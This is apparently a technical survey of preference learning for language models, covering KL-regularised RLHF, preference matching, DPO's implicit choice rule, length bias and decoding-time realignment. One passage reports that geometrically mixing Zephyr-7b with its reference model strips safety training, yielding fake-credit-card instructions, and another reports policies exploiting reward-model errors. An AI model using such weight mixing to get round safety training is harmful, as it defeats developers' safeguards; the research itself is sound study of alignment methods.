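If the reference model gives the first answer 99% of the probability and the second 1%, and labellers are evenly split, the model trained with β = 1 keeps the same probabilities. If 80% of labellers prefer the second answer, the trained model still gives the first 96%. Xiao and colleagues describe the danger as the loss of minority opinions, but in this case the trained model favours the answer that only a minority of labellers prefer.

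A perfect reward model doesn't remove the bias, because the error comes from the first factor in the formula, and the second is already exact. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change the first factor. Stopping training early can reduce the bias, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, but the target remains biased. They also show that the reference model's odds still affect the result if developers replace the KL divergence with any other f-divergence, the family of measures that includes KL.

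The size of the bias depends on how unevenly real reference models divide probability between answers. Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities under versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two language models from Meta. The reference model usually assigned nearly all of the pair's probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that differences in length explain part of this, which makes the measurement hard to interpret as a bias of opinion. A model could express two views equally often and still assign one short statement of the first view thousands of times the probability of one long statement of the second.

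### Deriving a regulariser that matches preferences

To remove the reference model's influence, Xiao and colleagues look for a function R, a regulariser, that makes preference matching optimal whatever the rewards are. Write π_i for the probability of answer i and r_i for its reward. The policy should maximise

Σ π_i [r_i + R(π_i)],

with the probabilities summing to one, and the solution should be π_i = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j).

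At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The derivative r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must therefore be the same for every answer. At the matching policy, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant, so

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

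The constants don't affect which policy is best, because their terms add the same amount to every policy's score. This holds even for C₂/π, whose average over the policy is C₂ times the number of possible answers. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy. So, apart from the constants, an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 is the only regulariser of this form that always matches preferences. This assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best policy.

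### The test on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B

When Xiao and colleagues applied the regulariser directly to OPT-1.3B, the trained model produced unreadable text, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. On Llama-2-7B the difference was smaller, 7.15 against 5.48. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so lower values mean more predictable text. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the enormous number of meaningless strings, on which the reward model may be unreliable. An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading probability over those strings, and nothing else in the objective keeps it away from them.

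Their solution uses −log π only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and the KL penalty elsewhere. They define the threshold for whole answers, but the values they tried, 0.1 to 0.5, are far above the probability of almost any long answer, so the implementation presumably applies the threshold to individual tokens. If so, their theorem about whole answers doesn't directly cover the experiment.

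The 2024 experiments measured matching by generating two answers to each test prompt and calculating the trained model's relative preference between them from its probabilities. The matching divergence is the KL divergence of this preference from the reward model's, averaged over prompts. Compared with ordinary RLHF, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B (41%).

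The Llama result is for β = 1, the value the theory requires, but the OPT result is for β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues treat the learned reward divided by β as the true reward, so the OPT model was matching preferences ten times as sharp as those the reward model had learned. At β = 1, the best OPT result was a fall from 1.17 to 0.89, or 24%.

Even the improved scores are far from a match. A model that was certain of one answer when the reward model gave it only a 21% chance would also score 1.57. On Llama, the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, and the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the regulariser was meant to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the policy on answers above it. Length strongly affects the probability of a string, so the longer answers may also account for some of the change in the matching score. The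 experiment shows that the regulariser improves this score, but it doesn't show that the models' answers became more representative of people's views.

### Is the target or the divergence to blame?

Later researchers treat the loss of variety as a wider problem of reinforcement learning but disagree about its cause. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute it to the target distribution. They start from the same odds between two answers under π_β. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.001, a lead of 0.1 in reward makes one answer about 10^43 times as probable as the other. When two answers have the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, their odds stay at the reference model's odds for every β. Lowering β to encourage exploration therefore doesn't make the rarer solution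 more likely relative to the more common one.

When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more probable. In the three-answer example, A overtakes C when β falls below ln 6 / ln 2.5, or 1.96, and overtakes B below ln 2 / ln 1.5, or 1.71. Developers therefore can't just raise β to protect variety, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also points out. At β = 2, the example gives the distribution (0.32, 0.34, 0.33), which is varied but hardly reflects the annotator's preferences.

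Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the model's loss of variety to reverse KL. For problems with checkable answers, their target is the original model with its incorrect answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. This is also the limit of π_β as β approaches zero, so they argue that the target itself preserves the model's variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, using a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Versions trained near forward KL solved more problems when allowed 256 attempts, while those near reverse KL were more often right on a single attempt.

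These accounts are compatible. The choice of divergence does not affect the optimum if a policy can reach its target exactly, the case GX-Chen and colleagues analyse. The Lean results suggest that real training does not reach the target, since changing the divergence while keeping the target fixed changed the outcome. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this could happen. When the network cannot represent the filtered distribution, a small β favours any policy that is almost always correct, and the policies of this kind that the network can represent may repeat a few correct answers. Preference matching would improve the target, but it would not guarantee variety if reverse KL training still failed to reach that target.

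A KL penalty towards a reference model biases the optimum, but it also limits the harm from incorrect rewards. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus while the model trained on its own new answers. The policies often exploited errors in the reward model, and the entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this, whereas training with a KL constraint stayed stable. The proof that an entropy bonus matches p* assumes a correct reward for every answer.

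### Should a model match preferences?

The case for matching assumes that annotators' choices reflect differences in taste. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that people like equally. A concentrated policy would use one of them almost every time, even though people don't prefer it. But they also note that annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. If those researchers are right, giving extra weight to the majority removes noise.

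If annotators pick a wrong answer over a right one 10% of the time, a matching policy repeats the error equally often. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, a KL penalty at β = 0.5 reduces the error rate to 1.2%, and pure maximisation reduces it to zero. Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. Someone must then sort the prompts, but many call for answers that involve both taste and fact. An annotator may reject a travel itinerary because they dislike museums or because the itinerary gives the wrong opening hours. Both reasons lower the same reward, and no setting of α or β can separate them, because each parameter sharpens or flattens the whole policy.

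Even if every choice reflects taste, a single model shouldn't necessarily answer in the same proportions. Suppose 90% of users want A, 10% want B, and the model can't tell who is asking. Always answering A satisfies 90% of requests. Matching the distribution, by answering A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, satisfies 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Matching makes each user in the minority 10 percentage points more likely to get their preferred answer and each user in the majority 10 points less likely, but the majority is nine times as large. Because matching lowers average satisfaction, the argument for it has to rest on fairness or the value of variety.

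Xiao and colleagues argue that knowing the proportions is valuable. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. However, a manager who asks a matching policy once receives one recommendation and cannot infer the split from it. An answer that stated the split would be more useful, and a policy that maximises reward could give that answer if annotators preferred it.

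Variety is easier to defend when users can draw several answers. With ten draws in the 90 to 10 case, a user who wants B has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. Slocum and colleagues found a similar benefit in mathematics. On hard grade-school problems with 128 attempts each, a model trained with a larger entropy bonus outperformed one trained with DPO by 10%, and it matched DPO's result with only 84 attempts. On easy and medium problems, DPO did best. They also found that intermediate values of α worked better in practice than 1, the value their theory associates with proportional representation, because text quality declined as α grew.

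Korbak and colleagues defend a full distribution even for tasks such as translation, where a user may want only the best output. A distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and it allows a developer to combine several samples. If a policy gives the right answer 90% of the time, for example, the most common of five independent answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting in this way recovers most of the accuracy lost by matching the distribution, but it takes five times the computation and works only for questions where it is clear whether two answers are the same.

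Maximising also assumes that the top-scoring answer is enough better than the rest to justify excluding them, which is doubtful. If people prefer one answer to another by 51% to 49%, a sample of 1,000 comparisons will favour the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, and a maximising policy will then always give that answer. The average user loses little, because the two answers are almost equally popular. The greater loss is in variety, since a model with millions of users gives all of them the same arbitrarily chosen answer.

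GX-Chen and colleagues propose a target that needs neither premise. They adjust the rewards so that every answer scoring above a chosen threshold has the same probability. On their 2026 project page, they report more variety without loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. If only A and B pass the threshold in the three-answer example, the optimum at a small β is close to (0.5, 0.5, 0). This keeps B without reproducing C, which is an advantage if C is an error. But if C is the favourite answer of one person in ten, the threshold removes it as completely as maximisation would.

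## A family of choice rules, and the training methods that assume them

Whether a model should match p* depends on what p* is, and that depends on the assumed choice rule. Under the Luce rule, an answer's score is log p*(x). Dumoulin and colleagues allow a wider range of scores. They suppose that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Ω(A) − Ω(B)), where Ω(x) = f(x) log p(x) + g(x) and f(x) > 0 for every x.

They call the formula for Ω a preference behavior distribution equation (PBDE). The function f sets how strongly an answer's score responds to its log-probability, and g adds or subtracts points for reasons unrelated to p. Both can differ from answer to answer, but the developer must specify them before training. For example, let f = 1 and suppose annotators give B a bonus of g(B) = ln 2 for its polite wording. With p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), A and B both score ln 0.6, so annotators choosing between them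 pick each half the time, although A is twice as probable under p*.

Replacing p with p* in the equation gives the annotator's choice rule, and replacing p with the policy π gives the language model's prediction of the choice.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 of Dumoulin and colleagues states that the expected loss has a single minimiser, π = p*, if the annotator and the model share f and g. The other conditions are the same as in Theorem 1.

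As in the proof of Theorem 1, any minimiser must reproduce the annotator's choice probabilities on every pair, so the two sets of scores differ only by a constant C:

f(x) log p*(x) + g(x) = f(x) log π(x) + g(x) + C.

The g terms cancel. Dividing by f(x) and exponentiating gives

p*(x) = π(x) exp(C / f(x)).

Under the plain Luce rule, the last factor is the same for every answer, and normalisation makes it 1. When f varies, the factor differs between answers and we can't take it outside the sum. But the probabilities in p* must still add up to one, so

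Σ π(x) exp(C / f(x)) = 1.

The left side is an average of the factors, weighted by π. If C were positive, every factor would exceed 1, and so would their average. For example, with C = 0.1 and f equal to 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for the three answers, the factors are 1.11, 1.22 and 1.49, and no weighted average of these equals 1. If C were negative, every factor would be below 1, and the average would be too. So C must be 0, and π(x) = p*(x) for every answer.

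This last step depends on f being positive. If f were positive for some answers and negative for others, some factors would be above 1 and others below 1, and a second policy might fit the choices just as well.

### Four rules and what each infers from the same choices

The table below lists four members of the family. The last column shows the p* inferred under each rule if A beats B two times in three, B beats C three times in four, and A beats C six times in seven. The length-normalised row assumes that A, B and C are one, two and three tokens long, and the DPO row uses the reference model (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

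| Rule | f(x) | g(x) | What the annotator compares | Inferred p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Luce | 1 | 0 | The probabilities of the whole answers | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Exponent γ, here 2 | γ | 0 | The same, but with more consistent choices when γ is larger | (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) |
| Length-normalised | 1 / length | 0 | The typical probability per token | (0.83, 0.17, 0.003) |
| DPO, here with β = 1 | β | −β log π_ref(x) | How far each answer's probability in p* exceeds its probability in the reference model | (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) |

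All four rules predict the choices perfectly, and no further comparisons would distinguish them. For a finite set of answers, this holds for any choice of f and g. We can add a constant C to the scores that explain the choices, subtract g, divide by f and exponentiate. The sum of the results rises steadily from zero towards infinity as C increases, so exactly one value of C makes them a probability distribution. Rafailov and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO, showing that β times the log-ratio between a policy and the reference model can represent any reward function up to a constant.

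That γ can't be inferred from choices is therefore one case of a larger problem. Comparisons can refute the whole family, as cyclic preferences do, but they can't show which member is correct. A developer has to justify f and g by other evidence about how people choose, or by the policy they lead to.

### Inclusive learning: the plain Luce rule in use

In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed inclusive learning from human feedback, a training method based on the plain Luce rule. It uses the model's own log-probability as the reward. They call a model inclusive if it preserves the whole population's distribution of preferred responses, and agglomerative if it puts all its probability on the response the majority prefers.

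They compared the two approaches on one prompt with two possible responses, −1 and 1. The pretrained model gave −1 with probability 0.77 and 1 with probability 0.23, while the population's preferred proportions were two thirds for −1 and one third for 1. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty didn't reach the one-third share for response 1 at any penalty strength they tried. A weak penalty let the share fall towards zero, and a strong one held it near its starting value. Under the formula for π_β, any reward that favours −1 reduces the share of response 1 below 0.23, whatever the value of β. Inclusive learning produced response 1 with the right probability, one third.

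With only two responses, however, the Luce rule fits any choice frequency strictly between 0 and 1. The experiment confirms that the method recovers a distribution when one exists, but it couldn't have revealed a population that violates the rule.

### How DPO follows from the KL-penalised optimum

DPO starts from a different place, the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty:

π_β(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

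Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β log(π_β(x) / π_ref(x)) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both answers, so the impractical sum Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues replace π_β with the policy they are training, π, and put the result into the reward-model loss. For a record with winner x_w and loser x_l, the loss becomes

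−log σ( β log(π(x_w) / π_ref(x_w)) − β log(π(x_l) / π_ref(x_l)) ).

In the three-answer example at β = 1, this loss is lowest at the KL-penalised optimum, (0.46, 0.35, 0.19).

Each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The size of the step is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, so records the model already predicts well have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

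### What DPO assumes about the annotator

This derivation does not concern how people think, but the DPO loss models choices using β log π(x) − β log π_ref(x), which is a PBDE with f = β and g = −β log π_ref. By Theorem 2, DPO recovers p* if annotators choose by the same rule, with p* in place of π. When Dumoulin and colleagues simulated such an annotator, DPO recovered the annotator's distribution.

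The rule implies that people judge how much an answer improves on the reference model. With p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and β = 1, A is three times as probable in p* as in the reference model, B is equally probable in both, and C is a fifth as probable. The annotator picks A over B 75% of the time and A over C 94% of the time. If the reference model already matched p*, the same annotator would be indifferent between any two answers, even if one was excellent and the other gibberish.

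Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that the rule could hold if preferences express only relative improvements, after correcting for the basic fluency of the outputs. This is plausible when both answers are fluent and the annotator ignores what they have in common. The rule is much less plausible as a literal description of how annotators choose. They don't see the reference model's probabilities, yet the rule predicts that a person with a fixed p* would choose differently between the same two texts if the developer switched reference models.

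The role of β is just as hard to defend. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets β to control how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model, but in the choice rule β measures how consistently people choose. At β = 0.1, the annotator in the example would pick A over C only 57% of the time, so a developer who lowers β to allow larger changes also assumes, under this interpretation, that annotators are less reliable. It seems better to treat DPO's rule as a consequence of the algebra than as a theory of annotators. The policy is then no longer an estimate of p*, and if annotators follow the plain Luce rule instead, DPO has a different optimum, which also depends on the reference model.

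### Why the plain Luce rule favours short texts

The length-normalised rule has a clearer psychological motivation, because it corrects the plain rule's bias against long texts. Suppose a 10-token sentence has a geometric mean probability of 0.1 per token and a 40-token sentence has 0.2. The longer sentence is more predictable per token, but its total probability is about 10^−28, compared with 10^−10 for the shorter one. An annotator who follows the plain Luce rule would almost never choose the longer one.

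A model can nevertheless generate almost only long texts, because many more long texts are possible. Dumoulin and colleagues argue that people have no reason to prefer short texts just because there are fewer of them. They also cite evidence that annotators in real preference datasets slightly favour longer responses.

Their alternative raises each probability to the power of one over the text's length:

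P(A chosen over B) = p*(A)^(1/|A|) / (p*(A)^(1/|A|) + p*(B)^(1/|B|)),

where |x| is the number of tokens in x. The quantity p*(x)^(1/|x|) is the geometric average of the token probabilities. In the example above, the annotator compares 0.2 with 0.1 and chooses the longer sentence two times in three. Because this is a PBDE with f(x) = 1/|x| and g = 0, Theorem 2 applies to it, and it is a case where f really does vary between answers.

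### Three simulated annotators on the One Billion Word Benchmark

To see how much the correction matters, Dumoulin and colleagues trained three language models on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard collection of English sentences. The first was trained on all sentences of fewer than 50 tokens, the second only on sentences of up to 20 tokens, and the third only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Each model served as the p* of a simulated annotator. The first model also generated the sentences for comparison, which the researchers sorted into short (up to 20 tokens), medium (21 to 29) and long (30 or more).

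| Annotator's training sentences | Comparison | Prefers the shorter, plain Luce | Prefers the shorter, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths | Short against medium | 90.9% | 40.4% |
| All lengths | Short against long | 99.3% | 36.2% |
| All lengths | Medium against long | 91.8% | 45.5% |
| Short only | Short against medium | 99.1% | 95.4% |
| Short only | Short against long | 100.0% | 100.0% |
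| Short only | Medium against long | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Long only | Short against medium | 91.9% | 24.9% |
| Long only | Short against long | 97.3% | 5.3% |
| Long only | Medium against long | 78.7% | 15.8% |

Under the plain rule, all three annotators prefer the shorter sentence in every comparison, so their choices barely reflect the lengths they were trained on. Under the normalised rule, the annotator trained on long sentences prefers short sentences to long ones only 5.3% of the time, while the annotator trained on short sentences still prefers short ones. The annotator trained on all lengths slightly prefers longer sentences. This may be because later words in a sentence are easier to predict, which raises the average probability per token.

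The simulation shows what each rule implies for a given p*, and it gives a strong reason to reject the plain rule when the texts differ in length. It contains no human choices, so it can't confirm that people compare average token probabilities.

### The opposite length bias in a trained model

If real annotators don't favour short texts, fitting the plain Luce rule to their choices can bias the model towards long ones. *RLHF and IIA*, a second paper by Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), simulated a population in which 60% of people prefer one kind of message, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares which message of a given kind they get. With ten messages of each kind, inclusive learning produced the majority's kind 60% of the time, as intended. The paper's formula for this share in the large-data limit is 15 / (15 + n), where n is the number of messages of the minority's kind, so the share falls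 to 13% when n is 100.

Xu and colleagues predict that the method will favour long messages, because an idea expressed in 1,000 words has many more equivalent wordings than one expressed in 10. They attribute the failure to Luce's axiom, which doesn't hold when some options are near-duplicates. But the pairwise choices in their simulation fit the Luce rule exactly, with a weight of 3 for each message of the first kind and 2 for each message of the second. Inclusive learning estimates p* correctly here, and the error comes from using p* as the policy, since p* counts every wording as a separate option.

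Length normalisation reduces this bias and can reverse it. Suppose there are 10 acceptable one-token answers and 100 acceptable two-token answers, and annotators are indifferent among all of them. The plain rule gives each answer the same probability, so the two-token answers receive 91% in total. The normalised rule gives a probability m to each one-token answer and m² to each two-token answer. Since 10m + 100m² must equal 1, m is about 0.062, and the two-token answers receive 38%. Under either rule, the policy produces one length more often than the other, even though the annotators have no opinion about length.

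The normalised rule also makes p* extremely sharp. If annotators pick one 40-token answer over another two times in three, the first must be 2^40 (about a trillion) times as probable under p*. A policy equal to this p* would have almost no variety among answers of that length. Choosing f(x) = 30/|x|, which is also in the family, would reduce the ratio to about 2.5, but comparisons provide no way to choose the number 30.

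Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, derive length normalisation without appealing to annotators. They summarise all the token probabilities in an answer with the single probability that fits them best. With KL divergence as the measure of fit, that probability is the geometric average, which gives the 1/|x| rule. With the Itakura-Saito divergence, they get a correction that adds points for each token. If the number of points per token is a fixed α, this correction is also a PBDE, with f = 1 and g(x) = α|x|. The derivation gives both corrections a mathematical rationale, but choosing between them requires choosing a divergence, and neither divergence comes from evidence about people.

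### Losses that the theorem does not cover

Some training methods use the policy's log-probabilities directly, as DPO does, but replace the cross-entropy loss. SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration from human feedback) uses a hinge loss,

max(0, δ − log(π(x_w) / π(x_l))),

which penalises a record until the winner's log-probability leads by a margin δ. A second term keeps the policy close to ordinary fine-tuned text. IPO (identity preference optimisation), designed to keep the reference model's influence when annotators are certain, uses a squared loss,

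[ log(π(x_w) / π_ref(x_w)) − log(π(x_l) / π_ref(x_l)) − 1/(2τ) ]²,

where τ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model.

The proof of Theorem 2 requires a loss that is lowest when the predicted choice probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy has this property, but the SLiC-HF and IPO losses contain no predicted probability. Their effect is easiest to see by finding the score gap that minimizes the loss for each pair separately, leaving out SLiC-HF's second term. The score is log π(x) for SLiC-HF and log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) for IPO.

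| Loss | A against B (A wins 67%) | B against C (B wins 75%) | A against C (A wins 86%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| Hinge, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared, τ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Only the cross-entropy gaps are consistent, because the first two add up to the third. With the other losses, no policy can achieve all three gaps, and the compromise depends on how often annotators see each pair.

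If the three pairs are equally common, the hinge loss is lowest when A leads B by δ and B leads C by δ. At δ = 1, the policy is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). This is near p*, but annotators with much stronger preferences, such as p* = (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), would produce the same policy, because training with this loss preserves the order of the answers but not the strength of the preferences. In their simulation, Dumoulin and colleagues found that δ smooths the learned distribution unevenly, and they describe δ as a limit on the difference in log-probability between any two outputs. The limit isn't strict, since A leads C by 2δ in this example.

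IPO responds to the strength of preferences, but it estimates win rates instead of p*. If both answers in each pair come independently from the same distribution, the squared loss is lowest when log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) equals answer x's average win rate against that distribution, divided by τ, plus a constant. An answer can therefore gain probability because the developer compared it with weaker answers, even if no annotator's opinion of it has changed.

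A broader theory by Zhou and colleagues covers some of these cases. It pairs a squared loss with a choice rule in which the probability of choosing A rises linearly with the score gap until it reaches 1. The theory requires a loss that never penalises a larger lead, so it excludes IPO's own loss, which starts to rise again when the winner's lead exceeds 1/(2τ). It does cover methods with a fixed margin, such as SimPO, a variant of DPO. With a margin of 1 and equal scores, each answer has a 27% chance of being chosen, and Zhou and colleagues interpret the remaining 46% as the chance that the annotator declines to choose. A PBDE cannot represent this, because its two choice probabilities always add up to one.

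They conclude from their main theorem that any strictly increasing loss can work with any choice rule in their framework, so developers can design a loss without tying it to a particular account of human choice. This doesn't extend Theorem 2, however. If annotators choose more consistently than the assumed rule implies, a policy fitted with DPO's logistic loss will still be sharper than p*.

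## Changing the optimal policy by changing the assumed choice rule

In Theorem 2, training recovers p* because the annotator and the model share a choice rule. If a developer deliberately gives the model a different rule, training leads to a different policy, which the developer can work out in advance if they know how annotators choose. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest doing this to influence the trained model. DPO already has this effect whenever annotators follow the plain Luce rule.

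### A formula for the optimum

Write Ω*(x) for the annotator's score, so that the annotator picks A over B with probability σ(Ω*(A) − Ω*(B)). The model predicts the choices with its own PBDE, f(x) log π(x) + g(x). As in the earlier proofs, the loss is lowest when the two sets of scores differ only by a constant C:

f(x) log π(x) + g(x) = Ω*(x) + C.

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = exp((Ω*(x) − g(x) + C) / f(x)),

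where C takes the one value that makes the probabilities sum to one.

If f varies between answers, the constant affects some of them more than others. In the earlier length-normalised example, with answers of one, two and three tokens, the probabilities are 0.6e^C, (0.3e^C)² and (0.1e^C)³, which sum to one when C is about 0.32.

If f is the same for every answer, the constant only rescales the whole distribution. For a Luce annotator, whose score is log p*(x), the formula becomes

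π(x) ∝ p*(x)^(1/f) exp(−g(x)/f),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A smaller f makes the policy sharper, and g raises or lowers individual answers. The minus sign means that a bonus in the choice rule lowers an answer's probability in the policy. For example, suppose the developer assumes that annotators give A a bonus of ln 2, with f = 1. Part of A's success then counts as the effect of the bonus, and the proportions change from 6:3:1 to 3:3:1.

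### Two ways to include the reference model

DPO uses f = β and g = −β log π_ref. For a Luce annotator, the formula gives

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) p*(x)^(1/β).

This is the KL-penalised optimum with log p* as the reward. Machine learning researchers call a distribution of this form a product of experts, because it multiplies two models' probabilities and rescales the result. An answer needs a reasonable probability under both models, since a value near zero from either makes the product tiny. A mixture averages the two distributions instead, so it would keep any answer that has a high probability under either one.

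The exponents in DPO's formula add up to more than one. If they added up to exactly one, the result would be a weighted geometric mean. Dumoulin and colleagues obtain it by setting f = 1/α and g = (1 − 1/α) log π_ref, which leads to

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(1−α) p*(x)^α.

As α rises from 0 to 1, the optimal policy moves from the reference model to p*, and above 1 it moves past p*. The table shows both rules in the three-answer example.

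| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| DPO, β = 4 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean, α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Geometric mean, α = 1, which is p* | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean, α = 2 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Dumoulin and colleagues checked DPO's formula with the simulated two-peaked annotator described earlier, who follows the Luce rule. They fitted a reference model to a wide bell curve centred on zero, then trained it with DPO at β = 1, 4 and 16. Each trained distribution matched the formula. The annotator's density is 2.67 times as high at −2.5 as at 2.5, and the reference model doesn't affect the policy's ratio between these points because it is symmetric about zero. By the formula, the policy keeps the annotator's ratio at β = 1 but reduces it to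 1.28 at β = 4 and 1.06 at β = 16. They also confirmed the formula for the geometric mean in a second simulation.

### When the reference model is already right

The two rules differ most clearly when the reference model already equals p*. DPO's optimum is then proportional to p*^(1 + 1/β), and at β = 1 this optimum is (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), so DPO training moves the model away from p*. The geometric mean leaves the model unchanged for every α, because p*^(1−α) p*^α equals p*.

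*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong et al., 2025) proves a more general result about DPO, IPO and other losses that depend on the policy only through its ratio to the reference model. Under mild assumptions, such a loss can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model already matches p*. The paper also proves that varying the regularisation weight can't make the optimal policy under these losses approach p* at one extreme and the reference model at the other. In a simulation with the same preferences as the example here, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a weight of 0.00001, DPO, IPO and a third variant all converged on the favourite answer.

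Their solution keeps the plain Luce rule and adds a separate penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π). In the simulation, this reached p* when the penalty was small. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public dialogue dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, it beat the dataset's preferred answers more often than a model trained with DPO did.

The geometric-mean rule also meets both of their criteria, so a separate penalty isn't the only solution. Their theorems don't apply to this rule because its score is (1/α) log(π/π_ref) + log π_ref, and the last term depends only on the reference model. Either solution is an improvement only if the developer wants the model to match p*. A developer who wants the most popular answer would see DPO's extra sharpness as an advantage.

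### Changing β after training

A developer doesn't have to settle on β before training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that the optimum for any other penalty strength is a geometric mixture of the reference model and one trained model:

π_(β/λ)(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(1−λ) π_β(x)^λ.

For instance, when λ = 2, we can get the β = 0.5 row of the table by squaring the β = 1 row, dividing by the reference model and rescaling.

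With real text, Liu and colleagues apply the mixture to each next token. This only approximates the formula for whole answers, and it requires running two models. They tested the approximation on a summarisation model trained at β = 0.1, covering penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. Another language model judged the summaries, and it generally rated the mixtures similarly to models retrained at each strength. Some weaker penalties also beat the original 0.1, but in other tests a very large λ made the text incoherent.

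The choice of β can also affect comparisons between methods. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO needed a well-chosen β to outperform ORPO, which uses no reference model and had earlier seemed better. The mixture also has uses beyond a single language model. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies it to diffusion models. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) shows that a weighted product of models tuned to different rewards is optimal for the weighted sum of those rewards.

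Anyone who has the weights of both models can make the same adjustment, so a developer who releases both doesn't control the final strength of the preference training. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on Zephyr-7b, a chat model with public weights, by asking how to make a fake credit card. The trained model's answer (λ = 1) advised against it. The mixture's answer at λ = 1/6 expressed disapproval but included a general overview, and the reference model's answer (λ = 0) contained instructions.

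### Correcting for length on purpose

The function g can also counteract a specific bias. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add k points per token to DPO's choice rule, so that g(x) = k|x| − β log π_ref(x). If r is the reward behind the annotators' choices, the optimum is

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp((r(x) − k|x|)/β).

A length bonus in the assumed choice rule becomes a length penalty in the optimal policy. With k = 0.01 and β = 0.1, ten extra tokens multiply an answer's weight by 0.37.

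Park and colleagues found that ordinary DPO lengthened answers far more than the data seemed to justify. In their dialogue dataset, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected answers 76, but DPO produced answers about twice as long. The correction brought the lengths much closer to those of the reference model and did not significantly change how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's preferred ones. Among models with similar answer lengths, however, those with the correction and a smaller β had win rates nearly 20% higher in dialogue and nearly 15% higher in summarisation than uncorrected models at β = 0.5. This suggests that the correction shortened answers without giving up the other changes that annotators wanted, although GPT-4 is known to favour long answers.

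The correction has two possible justifications, and training is identical under both. Annotators may reward length for its own sake, in which case k removes a bias from the estimate of what they want. Or they may prefer longer answers because these contain more useful information, in which case the developer is overriding their preference for the sake of brevity.

### How an accidental mismatch favours long texts

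A mismatch that the developer didn't intend can do serious harm. Suppose annotators follow the length-normalised rule, but the developer fits the plain Luce rule. The annotators' score is log p*(x) / |x|, while the model has f = 1 and g = 0, so the optimum is

π(x) ∝ p*(x)^(1/|x|).

The right side is the average probability per token, which doesn't shrink as a text gets longer. The share of each length then depends mainly on how many texts of that length exist, and there are more long texts than short ones.

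In the earlier example of 10 one-token and 100 two-token answers, p* gives the two-token answers 38% of the probability, but the fitted policy gives them 91%.

With a real vocabulary, most long strings are gibberish, so the fitted policy would produce almost only gibberish. DPO avoids this because its optimum for the same annotators is proportional to π_ref(x) p*(x)^(1/(β|x|)), and the reference model gives gibberish very little probability. If annotators are indifferent among all answers, this optimum is the reference model.

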